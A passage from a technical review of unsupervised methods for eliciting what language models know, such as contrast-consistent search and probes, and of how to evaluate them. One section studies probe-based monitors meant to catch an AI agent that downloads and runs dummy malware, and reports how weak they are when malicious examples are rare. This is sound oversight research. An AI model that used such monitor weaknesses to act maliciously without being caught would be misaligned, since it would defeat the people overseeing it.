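Farquhar and colleagues argue that a method would not depend on such details if it detected knowledge. They add that there is no principled way to choose the best prompt for eliciting what the model knows. A researcher with labels can choose the prompt with the highest accuracy, but a user without labels can't. A well-motivated loss does not help if an arbitrary choice of prompt determines what the method finds.

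The second part of the argument is stronger than the first. An instruction to read questions literally may change which answers are right. If someone asks what happens to people who break mirrors, "seven years of bad luck" correctly describes the superstition but is false as a claim about the world. The longer prompts may have helped by making clear which of these the question was about, and a user could decide that without any labels. The professor prompt is harder to justify, since naming a character should not change the answers. To separate the effect of clarifying the question from the effect of wording alone, an evaluator could leave out the default prompt and compare several wordings of the literal instruction.

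Prompts also affect supervised probes. Poulis and colleagues compared bare statements with the same statements preceded by "Is the following correct?" For simple facts, the truth direction learned with one format was almost perpendicular to the one learned with the other. Probes trained on bare statements became much less accurate at some layers when the question was added. A control experiment indicated that the different final punctuation mark was not responsible. However, probes trained with differently worded instructions had very similar directions. For these models, whether the prompt asked for a judgment mattered more than how it was worded. This fits Burns and colleagues' condition for CCS, that the model must be evaluating whether the text is true.

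An unsupervised method can be sensitive to the prompt for reasons other than its objective. A supervised probe trained separately on each prompt can serve as a control, as it does for planted features. If the probe also does badly with a prompt, CCS's failure with that prompt is only weak evidence against CCS's objective.

Farquhar and colleagues tried using many prompts at once on three other datasets and found no major effect on accuracy. Pooling prompts spares the user from choosing one, but it can't help if all the prompts make the same wrong feature stand out.

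### Random seeds and the lowest loss

The random seed determines where CCS starts its search for a direction. Schouten and Bloem ran CCS with 30 seeds on Llama 2 7B. They also tested their rewritten version, which has no seed. These are the accuracies for activations at the answer word:

| Dataset | Lowest | Median | Highest | Version without seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon (sentiment of reviews) | 94% | 94% | 94% | 94% |
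| SNLI (whether one sentence implies another) | 49% | 86% | 90% | 82% |
| RTE (the same kind of task) | 46% | 50% | 61% | 50% |
| COPA (causes and effects) | 51% | 55% | 68% | 53% |

The seed makes no difference on Amazon, but on SNLI it can determine whether a probe is good or useless. An average would hide this. If half the seeds gave 100% accuracy and half gave 50%, the mean would be 75%, even though no run scored 75%. Something close to this happened in the "Banana" and "Shed" experiment on Chinchilla, where the CCS probes that followed the added word differed from the rest only in their starting direction.

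To reduce the effect of the random seed, Burns and colleagues run CCS ten times and keep the run with the lowest loss. This helps if the bad runs got stuck during training, because their loss will usually be high. It doesn't help if the good and bad runs found different features that both give a low loss. If their losses are equal, the choice between them is still random.

Selecting the run with the lowest loss can also make matters worse. Suppose 45% of seeds lead to a rival feature that always has a slightly lower loss than truth. With ten runs, the rival is selected if at least one run finds it, which raises its chance of selection from 45% to 1 − 0.55¹⁰, or 99.7%. Another ten seeds would almost certainly lead to the same probe, so the result would look very stable. If truth had the lower loss, the selection would favor truth just as strongly.

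The published results don't show which case is more common. Farquhar and colleagues reported all 50 seeds instead of selecting one, so their results show the split but not which side has the lower loss. On COPA, the pleasantness of the answers ranked above truth in Schouten and Bloem's list of directions, which suggests that the wrong side can have the lower loss. But their measure of consistency differs from the CCS loss, so the lowest-loss CCS run might still have been a more accurate one. An evaluator could find out on any labeled benchmark by plotting each run's loss against its accuracy.

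Removing the random seed doesn't solve the problem either. The version without a seed gives the same answers every time, but on COPA only 53% of them are correct.

### Layers and starting labels

CCS's accuracy can also depend on the layer. Burns and colleagues found that it did better in the middle of T5 and UnifiedQA than at the end, and Wen and colleagues found that it varied considerably by layer on their benchmarks. Farquhar and colleagues found that the layer made little difference on Chinchilla. The best layer probably depends on the task. Poulis and colleagues' supervised probes became accurate in the early or middle layers for simple facts but much later for arithmetic, presumably because computing a sum takes more steps than recalling a fact.

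Disagreement between layers may just mean that the model has not yet computed the answer at the earlier layer. Agreement between neighboring layers is weak evidence, because each layer adds to the activations it receives and passes most of them on. Agreement between distant layers would be stronger evidence.

ICM starts its search from eight random labels instead of a randomly initialized probe. All eight will be wrong in about one run in 256, so a few successful runs are unlikely to include this case. Wen and colleagues tested it on TruthfulQA with Llama 3.1 8B. They started the search from correct, random or entirely wrong labels, then used ICM's final labels as examples in a prompt. Random labels led to about the same average accuracy as correct ones, with slightly more variation. Entirely wrong labels caused a moderate drop. Wen and colleagues explain that the search can correct early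 labels as it goes on.

This is good evidence that a few bad labels don't determine the outcome, but TruthfulQA made the test easier. Only the first few labels were wrong, and the consistency rule used the golden labels to group answers, so correcting one answer could correct several others. The search often got stuck when every example had a starting label, even if those labels were the model's own zero-shot predictions. Such predictions are more worrying than random labels because their errors may follow a pattern that the model can easily continue.

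The consistency rule also affects how much ICM varies between runs. Wen and colleagues report that removing it often leaves the best result unchanged but makes the search more likely to give every example the same label. Without the rule, the search rarely failed this way on TruthfulQA but almost always did on Alpaca. Someone who reported only the best of several runs without the rule could miss the problem.

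### Training sets with few bad examples

People who want to detect rare failures will mostly have examples of normal behavior. For example, an AI agent may write malicious code only once in thousands of tasks. If one sequence of commands in 10,000 is malicious, a random sample of 5,000 has a 61% chance of containing none. A researcher with labels can balance the normal and malicious examples, but a user of the method doesn't have the labels needed to do this.

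Contrast pairs do not remove the imbalance. If every command sequence is safe, the statement in each pair that calls the sequence safe is always the true one, so centering removes the average effect of truth along with that of the final word. Calibration fails because a rule that labels half the sequences safe and half unsafe can't be more than 51% accurate if 99% of them are safe.

Canavan and colleagues tested the effect of imbalance by varying the share of correct solutions in a GSM8K training set from 0% to 100%. They then measured how well each method ranked correct solutions above incorrect ones in a test set. CCS and the top principal component did much worse than with balanced data when all the training solutions were correct, as expected, but did as well or better when all of them were incorrect.

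The second result is surprising, because centering should remove the effect of truth in both cases. A possible explanation is that centering removes only the average effect. Suppose that a glaring error shifts the activation by −1.5 along the truth direction and a subtle one by −0.5. Subtracting the average of −1 leaves −0.5 and +0.5, so a probe can still find some variation along that direction. If correct solutions all shift the activation by about the same amount, centering leaves far less variation to find. Measuring the variation along a supervised truth direction, separately for correct and incorrect solutions, would test this. Whatever the reason, a monitoring dataset is usually closer to the harmful case, in which nearly all the examples are good.

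The second experiment was closer to real monitoring. Canavan and colleagues used sequences of ten commands that an AI agent, mostly GPT-4o mini, had issued while carrying out a system administrator's tasks. In the malicious sequences, the agent downloaded a dummy malware file and ran it at the tenth step. The training sets were 50%, 99% or 100% safe, and the methods had to rank safe sequences above malicious ones from tasks not used in training. With 99% or 100% safe examples, no method that learned from the training set exceeded an AUROC of 0.75. (The easy-to-hard probe, which learns from other data, was unaffected by the balance.)

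An AUROC of 0.75 would be a poor result for a monitor. If one sequence in 1,000 is malicious, a reviewer who starts with the most suspicious would read about 250 safe ones, on average, before reaching it. CCS reached only 0.75 with Llama 3.1 8B even when the training data was balanced, so imbalance is not the only cause. The scores may also overstate how well the methods detected malice, because the dataset contained an unintended clue. A weaker model had written at least one of the commands in 58% of the safe sequences but in none of the malicious ones, so a method could have gained some accuracy by recognizing that model's style.

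Canavan and colleagues suggest labelling the training set roughly with a weak classifier, such as zero-shot prompting, and resampling it to be more balanced. They warn that salient features or unanswerable questions could mislead the classifier. Resampling also helps little when one class is rare. If 1% of the sequences are malicious and the classifier is right about 80% of each kind, it will flag 20.6% of all the sequences, but only about 4% of those will be malicious. A new training set with equal numbers of flagged and unflagged sequences would be about 2% malicious, hardly more balanced than before. Bootstrapping has a similar problem if its prompt must contain as many "malicious" examples as "safe" ones, because nearly all of the "malicious" labels will be wrong.

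### What to report

A mean over prompts and seeds describes a typical result, but a user without labels may get an unusual one. An evaluation should therefore also report the worst result among prompts that a reasonable person might write. It should state how many prompts were tried, since the worst of 30 will usually be lower than the worst of five. If accuracies across prompts follow a bell curve, the worst of ten will average about 1.5 standard deviations below the mean. With the figures from Burns and colleagues, that is roughly 66% for CCS and 58% for calibrated zero-shot, so CCS's lead grows from 4 points in the mean to about 8 points in the worst case.

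The evaluator should report the run from every random seed and mark the one that the method's own selection rule would choose. If the runs fall into two groups, the evaluator should find out what each group detects before averaging their results.

A report should also give how often the runs agree on individual answers, and how often they would agree if their errors were unrelated. Overall agreement is nearly meaningless on unbalanced data. For example, two monitors that each flag a random 1% of sequences will agree about 98% of the time, because both label nearly everything safe. The share of sequences flagged by both monitors, out of those flagged by at least one, is more informative. For these two monitors, it would be about one in 200.

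At least one training set should have the balance of good and bad examples expected in use, even if that means no bad examples. The test set still needs enough bad examples to measure whether the method can find them, so the evaluator will usually have to create some or collect them elsewhere.

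## Transfer to other domains and to harder questions

A method can give the same answers with every prompt and seed and still depend on a quirk of its training data. On COPA, for instance, the direction that ranked above truth separated pleasant answers from unpleasant ones. A transfer test, which trains a probe on one dataset and tests it on another, can reveal such quirks. A probe that had learned to detect pleasantness should do little better than chance at sorting news stories by topic. Claiming accuracy on one benchmark doesn't require a transfer test, but claiming that a method works on questions nobody can check does, because those questions will be very different from the ones in any benchmark.

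Good transfer can't show that a probe tracks truth rather than human belief, because human belief is as general a feature as truth. Suppose people answer 95% of the questions correctly in each of ten datasets. A probe that perfectly predicts what people believe will score 95% on all ten, whichever one it was trained on.

### The CCS transfer grid

Burns and colleagues trained CCS on each of their ten datasets and tested every probe on all ten, for each of their six models. The tasks differ widely, and so do the answer words, which are "Yes" and "No" in some datasets and "Positive" and "Negative" in others. Probes trained on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8% in transfer, 0.6 points more than CCS averages when the training and test questions come from the same dataset. Burns and colleagues suspect that Amazon works well because right and wrong answers are especially far apart in the activations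 when the task is easy. Training on movie reviews gave about the same accuracy as training on DBpedia, a topic classification dataset. A probe trained on all the datasets together averaged 71.5%, so a single direction did about as well as ten separate ones.

The average hides some weak cells in the grid. Burns and colleagues describe transfer as good on most datasets, and an average of 71.8% could come from seven targets at 81% and three at chance. A weak cell should be interpreted alongside the rest of its row and column. If every probe does badly on one target, including the probe trained there, the target is hard for CCS and the cell is little evidence about transfer. If the probe from one training set does badly on every target, CCS probably found something peculiar to that training set. A weak cell in an otherwise strong row and column is the clearest sign that a direction failed to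 transfer. The grid should also have a row for untrained random probes, which averaged about 75% on some of the easier datasets in Roger's experiments. These probes have learned nothing that could transfer, so transfer is impressive only to the extent that it beats that row.

Burns and colleagues centered and rescaled the activations separately for each dataset, so the probe was partly adapted to new data. This can greatly affect its accuracy. Suppose that true texts lie at +1 along the probe's direction in the training data and false ones at −1, but that in the new data they lie at +6 and +4. Without new centering, the probe would call everything true. Subtracting the new average of 5 restores the values to +1 and −1, so the probe classifies every text correctly.

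Centering requires no labels, so it is a fair step for a user who has a large batch of unlabeled questions with a reasonable mix of answers. But the grid is evidence only that the direction transfers, not that the cut-off does, and a monitor that judges one case at a time needs both.

Choosing whichever sign of the probe scores better on each test set is a more serious problem when testing transfer, because it hides when a probe reverses in a new domain. Such reversals happen, and a single word can cause them.

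### Statements with "not"

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) trained supervised probes for Meta's LLaMA 30b, using labeled statements about subjects such as animals, cities and inventions. The probes were small neural networks with several layers. On a subject left out of training, they were 69–97% accurate, which looks like successful transfer. Levinstein and Herrmann then negated some of the statements about scientific facts and companies, changing "The earth orbits the sun" to "The earth doesn't orbit the sun".

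| Test statements | Layer 52 | Layer 56 | Layer 60 (last) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 81.0% | 82.1% | 82.6% |
| Negated facts | 37.3% | 37.3% | 40.8% |
| Negated facts, with extra training | 60.1% | 56.8% | 52.6% |
| Companies | 74.2% | 76.6% | 72.2% |
| Negated companies | 43.1% | 46.0% | 55.5% |
| Negated companies, with extra training | 59.6% | 62.9% | 56.7% |

Before the extra training, five of the six results on negated statements are below chance. A probe that scored 82% on facts but ignored "not" would score roughly 18% on their negations. The probes actually scored 37–41%, between those two figures, so they seem to have picked up a mixture of truth and something that negation reverses. The extra training raised accuracy to only 53–63%, even though it included the original version of every test statement and negated statements from the other subject.

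Levinstein and Herrmann also ran CCS, using each statement and its negation as a contrast pair. The losses were very low, but accuracy was only 50–57%. It could not fall below 50% because they kept whichever sign of the probe scored higher. The last-layer probe was detecting the word "not", which centering was supposed to hide. It gave statements without "not" an average probability of 0.97 and negated ones an average of 0.04.

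These figures come from a probe with a hidden layer, and they might differ for the linear probe that standard CCS uses. Centering gives the two groups of texts the same mean, which makes them hard for a linear probe to separate, but a probe with a hidden layer can still use differences in the groups' spread or shape. Levinstein and Herrmann report similar outcomes in a variety of settings, so the probe's form is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

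Levinstein and Herrmann also expect such failures on conceptual grounds. Labeled training data can only contain statements that people can label with confidence, and on those statements truth coincides with many other properties, such as "true and contains no negation", "true and commonly believed" and "believed by most Westerners". CCS doesn't need labels, but they argue that coherence cannot single out truth either, because for any property P, the probability that a statement is true and has P, plus the probability that it is false or lacks P, equals 1.

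The identity is correct, but CCS checks something slightly different. It compares a probe's output for a statement with its output for the statement's negation. If most people reject a true statement, neither it nor its negation is both true and commonly believed, so a probe for that combined property outputs 0 for both and has a consistency loss of 1. CCS therefore penalizes some of the properties on the list, though not plain human belief, if the training data contains questions people get wrong.

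### How far supervised truth directions carry

Either the probes or the model could be causing the failures on negated statements. Marks and Tegmark had earlier presented evidence that truth directions generalize across topics and sentence structures. Poulis and colleagues point out that this evidence came from particular layers and only from factual statements.

In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that the model is responsible. They trained four kinds of supervised probe on plain statements about each of six subjects and tested them on the negated versions.

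| Model | Subjects on which the probes transferred |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, base and chat | 0 of 6 |
| Llama 2 13B, base and chat | 4 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and instruct | 4 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, base | 5 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, instruct | 6 of 6 |

The trend is clear, but Bao and colleagues count any AUROC above 0.5 as successful transfer, which is a low standard. A probe that ranked statements at random would meet it on about three subjects out of six.

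The choice of layer may also explain some of the middle rows. Bao and colleagues read layer 12 of the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. Poulis and colleagues found that at layer 12 of the instruct version, a direction that reverses on negated statements still accounts for about a third of the variation related to truth, as much as one that does not reverse. The reversing direction fades in later layers, so probes from a later layer of the 8B model might have succeeded on more subjects. This wouldn't explain Levinstein and Herrmann's results, which come from the last few layers of an older model.

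Probes trained on simple statements can also work on questions and answers. Bao and colleagues tested theirs on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, and on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. On MMLU, the probes generally ranked answers better than probes trained on MMLU itself. On TriviaQA, 55.3% of the answers sampled from Llama 3.1 8B were correct. One probe accepted about 80% of these answers, and 64.1% of those it accepted were correct. The probe was useful but far from reliable, since it kept about 93% of the right answers but removed only about 35% of the wrong ones.

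Most people don't know the answers to specialist exam questions, so the MMLU result is some evidence that the probe doesn't only track ordinary opinion. But experts know the answers, and textbooks contain them, so the probe could still be tracking expert opinion. Bao and colleagues think their probes likely capture an overlap between widely accepted beliefs and objective facts.

Transfer gets much worse when a question takes several steps. Poulis and colleagues used statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of cities. A probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUROC of 0.57 on lists of five, while a probe trained on lists of five reached 0.82. Similarly, probes trained on sums with two operations stayed below 0.65 on sums with three. Transfer from arithmetic to simple facts was much better. A probe trained on sums with one operation averaged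 0.96 on factual statements, and 1.0 when the model was prompted to judge correctness. Good transfer from arithmetic to simple facts is therefore weak evidence that a probe trained on easy questions will work on hard ones.

A low score on hard questions may mean that the probe failed to transfer, or that the activations contain less to find. In an example from *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026), small networks learned to combine the results of several studies, and a probe estimated a quantity that depended partly on information hidden from the network. On a different kind of data, the share of variation that the probe explained fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the maximum that could be explained from the input also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47. The probe recovered 78% of the range between what simple inputs already predicted and this maximum before the change, and 82% after it.

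The same calculation shows that the lists of cities are a real failure of transfer. The probe trained on two cities recovered only 22% of the gap between the floor of 0.5 and the ceiling of 0.82. Garg also recommends a stricter floor, set by the performance of a classifier that sees only the text. If that classifier transfers as well as the probe, the model's activations have added nothing.

### When transfer fails but a shared direction exists

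A failed transfer doesn't prove that a model lacks a general representation of truth. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on five kinds of statements: those true or false by definition, as facts about the world, by logic, within a work of fiction, or (in a looser sense) ethically. With Llama 3.3 70B, a probe trained on any one kind worked well on the other four. But these probes did little better than chance, with AUROCs of about 0.55, on two further datasets. In one, the model had changed its answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. In the other, the model was prompted to pretend to be dishonest, and true statements were labelled as lies because they went against what the user expected.

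The dataset with the dishonest character is useful because it separates the literal truth from what the user expects. A probe that tracked the truth would have an AUROC near 0 on it, and one that tracked the user's expectations would have an AUROC near 1, so a result of about 0.55 fits neither.

When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the domains together, it did well on every one. They conclude that general truth directions exist, even though probes trained on a single domain may miss them. If they are right, a failed transfer doesn't show that a model lacks a general truth direction. But their result doesn't help with a domain that nobody can label, because the joint probe had labels from each domain on which it was tested. In a space with thousands of dimensions, the general direction could also be a sum of several narrow features, a possibility Ying and colleagues raise after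 finding that it was a poor way to influence the model. Pushing Llama 3.1 8B's activations along most of the narrow directions slightly strengthened its preference for correct answers to factual questions, while pushing along the general one slightly weakened it. The effects were small, and the test covered only factual questions. Still, Levinstein and Herrmann hold that a probe's reading counts as a model's belief only if the model uses it, and the direction that transfers most widely may not meet that condition.

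Ying and colleagues also found a measure that predicts transfer almost perfectly (R² = 0.98). For two probe directions w and v, and the covariance matrix Σ of the test activations, it is

similarity = wᵀΣv / √(wᵀΣw · vᵀΣv)

This measure is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test texts. Its success is not very surprising, since a probe whose scores closely follow those of a good probe will also be good. The ordinary angle between the directions predicted transfer much less well (R² = 0.56), because it weights all dimensions equally, including those in which the activations hardly vary. An evaluator without labels for the hard questions could train one probe on easy labeled questions and another with CCS on the hard ones, then compute the correlation between their scores on the hard questions. A low correlation would mean that at least one of the probes was not tracking truth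 well, but a high one would be only mildly reassuring, because both might follow human belief.

### Easy labels as the method to beat

People who can't label hard questions can usually label easy ones, so an unsupervised method has to beat a probe trained on easy labels, not just zero-shot prompting. Canavan and colleagues trace this approach partly to a 2024 paper by Hase and colleagues, *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*. In the experiments with quirky models, supervised probes trained on easy questions beat CCS on harder ones.

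In an extreme version of the idea, Canavan and colleagues used their probe trained on number comparisons to pick out the AI agent's malicious command sequences. With Llama 3.1 70B, the probe's AUROC was 0.87, while no other method exceeded 0.75 when the training data was nearly all safe. A reviewer looking for one malicious sequence in 1,000 would then read about 130 safe ones first, instead of about 250. The comparison gave the fully unsupervised probes an advantage, because Canavan and colleagues chose those probes' signs using the test labels, whereas the easy labels had already fixed the number probe's sign.

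With the 8-billion-parameter model, the same probe reached 0.67, below the 0.75 that CCS achieved with balanced training data. The larger model may represent truth more consistently across tasks, as the results on negated statements suggest, but two models and one target are not enough to establish a trend. A user without labels for the hard task also couldn't tell which of the two cases applied.

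Combining the two approaches ought to help, since CCS can look for directions that matter in the hard data and the easy labels can exclude those that aren't truth. Canavan and colleagues trained a probe on a weighted sum:

loss = CCS loss on the hard questions + λ × supervised loss on the easy ones

The combination helped only partially and unreliably. On the command sequences, it was among the methods that scored 0.75 or lower when nearly all the training data was safe, so with the larger model it did worse than the easy labels alone. A very large λ would have recovered the number probe, which scored 0.87. The result therefore depends on λ, and finding the best value requires labels from the hard task.

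A simple example shows how the combination could follow political leaning instead of factual correctness, as it did on LIAR. Suppose that truth changes a statement's score by 1 in either direction, political leaning changes it by 3, and the probe adds the two. Number comparisons have no political leaning, so the probe gets all of them right. On political statements, political leaning decides every answer because its effect is larger. Easy labels can rule out a rival feature only if that feature varies in the easy data.

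### A test on questions that people get wrong

A transfer test can separate truth from human belief only if its target domain is one where common belief is mistaken. The training questions can be ones that people answer correctly, such as simple sums or the locations of cities. To choose the target questions, the evaluator would survey ordinary people and keep the questions that most of them get wrong but that measurement or expert work has settled. The evaluator should also have independent evidence that the model knows the answers. Half of the target questions should concern false claims that people accept, such as the Great Wall of China being visible from the Moon, and half should concern true claims that people reject. Otherwise a probe could pass by calling everything false. A second set of questions from the same domain, which people answer correctly, would show whether the probe fails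 just because the subject has changed.

| What the probe tracks | Accuracy where people are right | Accuracy where people are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | 100% | 100% |
| Common belief | 100% | 0% |
| Statements that are both true and commonly believed | 100% | 50% |
| What textbooks assert | 100% | 100% |
| A quirk of the training data | 50% | 50% |

These are the scores of ideal probes. Real probes will score somewhere in between. With 200 questions of each kind, the standard error would be at most 3.5 points.

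The evaluator has to fix every choice before looking at any target labels, including the prompt, layer, seed, cut-off, probe weights and, above all, the probe's sign. Centering on unlabeled target questions is acceptable if the evaluator specifies it in advance and users would have a similar batch. The evaluator should also run the same test, under the same rules, on the probe trained on easy labels. If that probe does as well as CCS or ICM, the unsupervised method has added nothing in that domain.

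None of the transfer results above comes from such a test. Even a clear pass would not rule out the possibility in the textbook row of the table, because a model could represent what experts assert without representing whether they are right. Ruling that out requires questions that experts also get wrong.

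## Testing on tasks people cannot label

Unsupervised elicitation would be most useful on questions that even experts get wrong, but it is hardest to test on those questions because measuring its accuracy requires correct answers that people can't supply. Evaluators can get around this by using questions that people judge badly but whose answers are known from a source other than human judgment.

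| Source of the answers | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Labels that exist but that the evaluator withholds | A math benchmark | People can judge the questions, so human belief is usually right |
| Records of facts that readers judge badly | The gender that a blog's author reported | Nothing may tempt the method toward a human error |
| Later events and proofs | An election result, or the disproof of a conjecture | Answers come slowly, and the model may not have known them |

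Almost all the results described so far rely on withheld labels. Withholding labels shows whether a method can work without them, but it doesn't make the questions harder for people, so a method that reports human belief will still score well.

### Predicting an author's gender

Wen and colleagues wanted a task that models do much better than people, so they chose predicting a blogger's gender. They say they wanted to study an ability that pretrained models already have, not to improve it. For each item, the model reads two posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and picks the one more likely to be the man's. The bloggers reported their own gender, so labels exist even though readers find the task hard. For comparison, five annotators labeled 100 test pairs. All were native speakers with extensive experience of reading and writing.

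Shrivastava and colleagues later repeated the zero-shot and golden-label measurements, with somewhat different results.

| Source of the judgments | Accuracy, Wen and colleagues | Accuracy, Shrivastava and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 60% | – |
| Zero-shot | about 65% | about 75% |
| GPT-4o's labels | 77.0% | – |
| ICM's labels | 79.7% | – |
| Golden labels | 80.5% | about 78% |

ICM's lead over the annotators is too large to be chance, since an accuracy of 60% on 100 pairs has a standard error of about 5 points. But the annotators' figure is probably an average over individuals. Their accuracy on 48 training pairs was 53.8%, which isn't a whole number of pairs, so it can't come from a majority vote. If five annotators are each right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, their majority vote is right 68% of the time. A majority vote would be a fairer human baseline,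 and ICM would still beat it easily.

The replication doesn't affect the comparison with people, but it greatly reduces the credit ICM deserves. Asking the model directly was already about 15 points more accurate than the annotators and only about 3 points less accurate than using golden labels, which left little for any elicitation method to recover. Shrivastava and colleagues also matched golden few-shot accuracy with a single round of bootstrapping, and their run of ICM on this dataset fell well short of the published accuracy.

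The task is a better test than Alpaca in one respect. Examples with random labels helped almost as much as examples with golden labels on Alpaca, but on the gender dataset they made the model significantly worse than no examples at all. A method therefore has to find reasonably good labels to do well on the gender dataset.

It is less clear whether the task contains the kind of human error that an elicitation method has to avoid. Annotators who are right 60% of the time may mostly be guessing, and guesses follow no pattern, so ICM would have no human-belief feature to find by mistake. Or the annotators may share stereotypes about what men and women write about, and then their errors would follow a pattern that a model could easily continue.

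Measuring how often the annotators agree would help show whether their errors come from a shared belief. If their errors were independent, two annotators who are each right 60% of the time would agree on 52% of the pairs, and all five would be wrong together on about 1%. Much higher figures would suggest a shared belief. The evaluator could then score ICM on the pairs that most annotators got wrong, which would be a real-world version of the earlier example with 70 questions that people get wrong.

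Even then, ICM's success on the gender task would be weak evidence of how it would do on questions where the training data is full of confident errors. Pretraining text contains many posts whose writers reveal their gender in passing, so a model can learn how men and women actually write, whatever readers assume. The model therefore has better evidence than people do, and little text that would lead it to the wrong answer. With a common misconception, the training text itself repeats the mistake.

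### When the answer key is wrong

Even on hard questions written by experts, a model that is better than the experts will sometimes be right where the answer key is wrong. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics, each with a definite answer. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. The best agent, which used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at first seemed to have made several mistakes. When the physicists looked more closely, they found subtle errors in their own solutions, and in each of these cases the agent's answer matched the corrected solution. Its final score was 49 out of 50.

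TheoPhysEval tests problem solving with web search and code, not elicitation. But the same thing would happen to an elicitation method that worked as intended. The evaluator would at first see a list of apparent errors, and some of these would be the method's best results.

Faulty answer keys are common. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), Ansari, Sun and colleagues asked physicists to audit six physics benchmarks. On the three that draw on public material, the physicists reviewed 152 cases that had been counted as errors by GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model. They attributed only four to the model and the other 148 to flawed questions, wrong reference answers or bad grading. In one case, a grading program gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the answer key listed the equivalent expression √6P/18. The model's accuracy on the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark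 written by experts, rose from 47% to 79% after the audit, although the second figure covers only the 116 of 202 questions that the physicists kept.

On four of the six benchmarks, the physicists reviewed only questions where the benchmark had marked all of the model's attempts wrong. Such a review can raise a score but can hardly lower it, because it skips questions where the model's answer matches a wrong answer key. This matters little when the answer is a long number, because two wrong numbers rarely match, but on a true-or-false question a wrong label always matches a wrong key.

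An elicitation study should therefore also review a sample of the questions on which the method and the key agree. Suppose they disagree on 80 of 1,000 questions, and experts side with the method on 50 of these and with the key on 30. If the evaluator stopped there, the method's accuracy would appear to be 97%. But if the experts also check 100 of the 920 agreements and find two where both are wrong, that suggests about 18 such errors among the 920. The method's estimated accuracy is then about 95%, and the key's is about 93%. The experts should not know which answer came from the method.

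This procedure works only if experts can recognize the right answer when they see it. In physics they often can, because checking a solution is usually easier than finding one. If the physicists had not found their own mistakes, they would have kept the original answer key and marked the agent's correct answers as wrong.

### Answers that arrive later

Some questions that nobody can answer today will have clear answers in a few months or years. Researchers could collect such questions, run the method, publish its answers along with every setting, and wait. No labels could leak into the evaluation, because nobody would have them yet. A quicker version would use an older model and questions settled since its training data ended. But the researchers would then know the answers while choosing the prompt and the layer, so they would have to make those choices using other data.

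Resolved forecasts and machine-checked proofs are both promising sources, but no elicitation study appears to have used resolved forecasts in this way, and none of the studies described so far used machine-checked proofs.

A proof checker is a program that verifies every step of a proof written in a formal language, so its result doesn't depend on expert opinion. Chandra and colleagues note that AI agents have recently solved important open problems in mathematics, including the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, for which OpenAI released a formal proof. Disproved conjectures would be especially useful, because experts may have leaned toward believing them. The unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among a set of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, was recently disproved. A mathematician might well have labeled it "True" a few years ago, so a method that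 labeled it "False" using a model trained before the disproof would not be repeating the mathematician's opinion.

A single disproved conjecture is weak evidence, since a coin flip would also mark it "False" half the time. Well-known disproofs are rare, and with only a dozen, the standard error of an accuracy near 50% is 14 points. Computers could prove or disprove many newly generated statements instead, but people would have no opinion about most of them, so a method could do well without having to contradict a mistaken human belief. The evaluator also has to check that each formal statement means the same as the sentence shown to the model, because a proof checker can't confirm that.

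The model may also not have known the answer. An agent may find a proof after hours of work even though the underlying model does not know the answer when it only reads the statement. CCS uses activations from a single reading, so if it fails on such a statement, it is probably because those activations did not contain the answer.

Forecasting questions are much more plentiful. Public forecasts made before an event also record what people believed, so an evaluator can select the questions on which the method and the public disagree. But outcomes depend partly on chance. If every event in a test has a 70% chance of happening, even a perfect forecaster who has to answer yes or no will be right only 70% of the time.

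The evaluator should therefore score probabilities. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't), where lower is better. For an event with a 70% chance, a forecast of 0.7 has an expected Brier score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, while a forecast of 1 has an expected score of 0.30. The total CCS loss, however, is lower for the forecast of 1. It is 0.09 for a probe with p(yes) = 0.7 and p(no) = 0.3, and zero for one with p(yes) = 1 and p(no) = 0. CCS would need a different confidence term before forecasts could be a fair test of it. ICM has a similar limitation because it outputs true-or-false labels, although an evaluator could use the probabilities behind them.

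### Questions with no right answer

An evaluator can test for overconfidence without knowing any answers, because any confident answer is a failure when a question has no right answer, or none that the model could know. Canavan and colleagues tested this by mixing candidate solutions to GSM8K problems with political statements, such as the claim that the right to bear arms is a fundamental part of personal liberty. A good method would give very high truth scores to correct solutions, very low scores to incorrect ones, and intermediate scores to the political statements.

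They measure this with relative confidence. Let G be the truth scores for the math solutions and P the scores for the political statements, with means μG and μP. Let X be an equal mixture of the two sets. Then

relative confidence = ½Var(G) / Var(X)

Var(X) = ½Var(G) + ½Var(P) + ¼(μG − μP)²

Relative confidence is the share of the total variance that comes from differences among the math scores. Suppose that a method gives every correct solution a score of +3 and every incorrect one −3, with equal numbers of each. Then Var(G) is 9 and μG is 0. The result depends on how the method scores the political statements:

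| Political scores | Var(P) | μP | Var(X) | Relative confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0 | 0 | 0 | 4.5 | 100% |
| Half +1, half −1 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 90% |
| Half +3, half −3 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 50% |
| All +6 | 0 | 6 | 13.5 | 33% |

In the first row, the method's outputs favor no political position. In the third, they are as confident about politics as about math. In the last, they mainly separate politics from math.

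With Llama 3.1 70B, every unsupervised and easy-to-hard method that Canavan and colleagues tested had a relative confidence below 60%. If the two sets of scores have the same mean, this implies that the political scores vary at least two-thirds as much as the math scores. Some of these methods had an AUROC above 0.8 on the math problems, so an evaluator who tested them only on math would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

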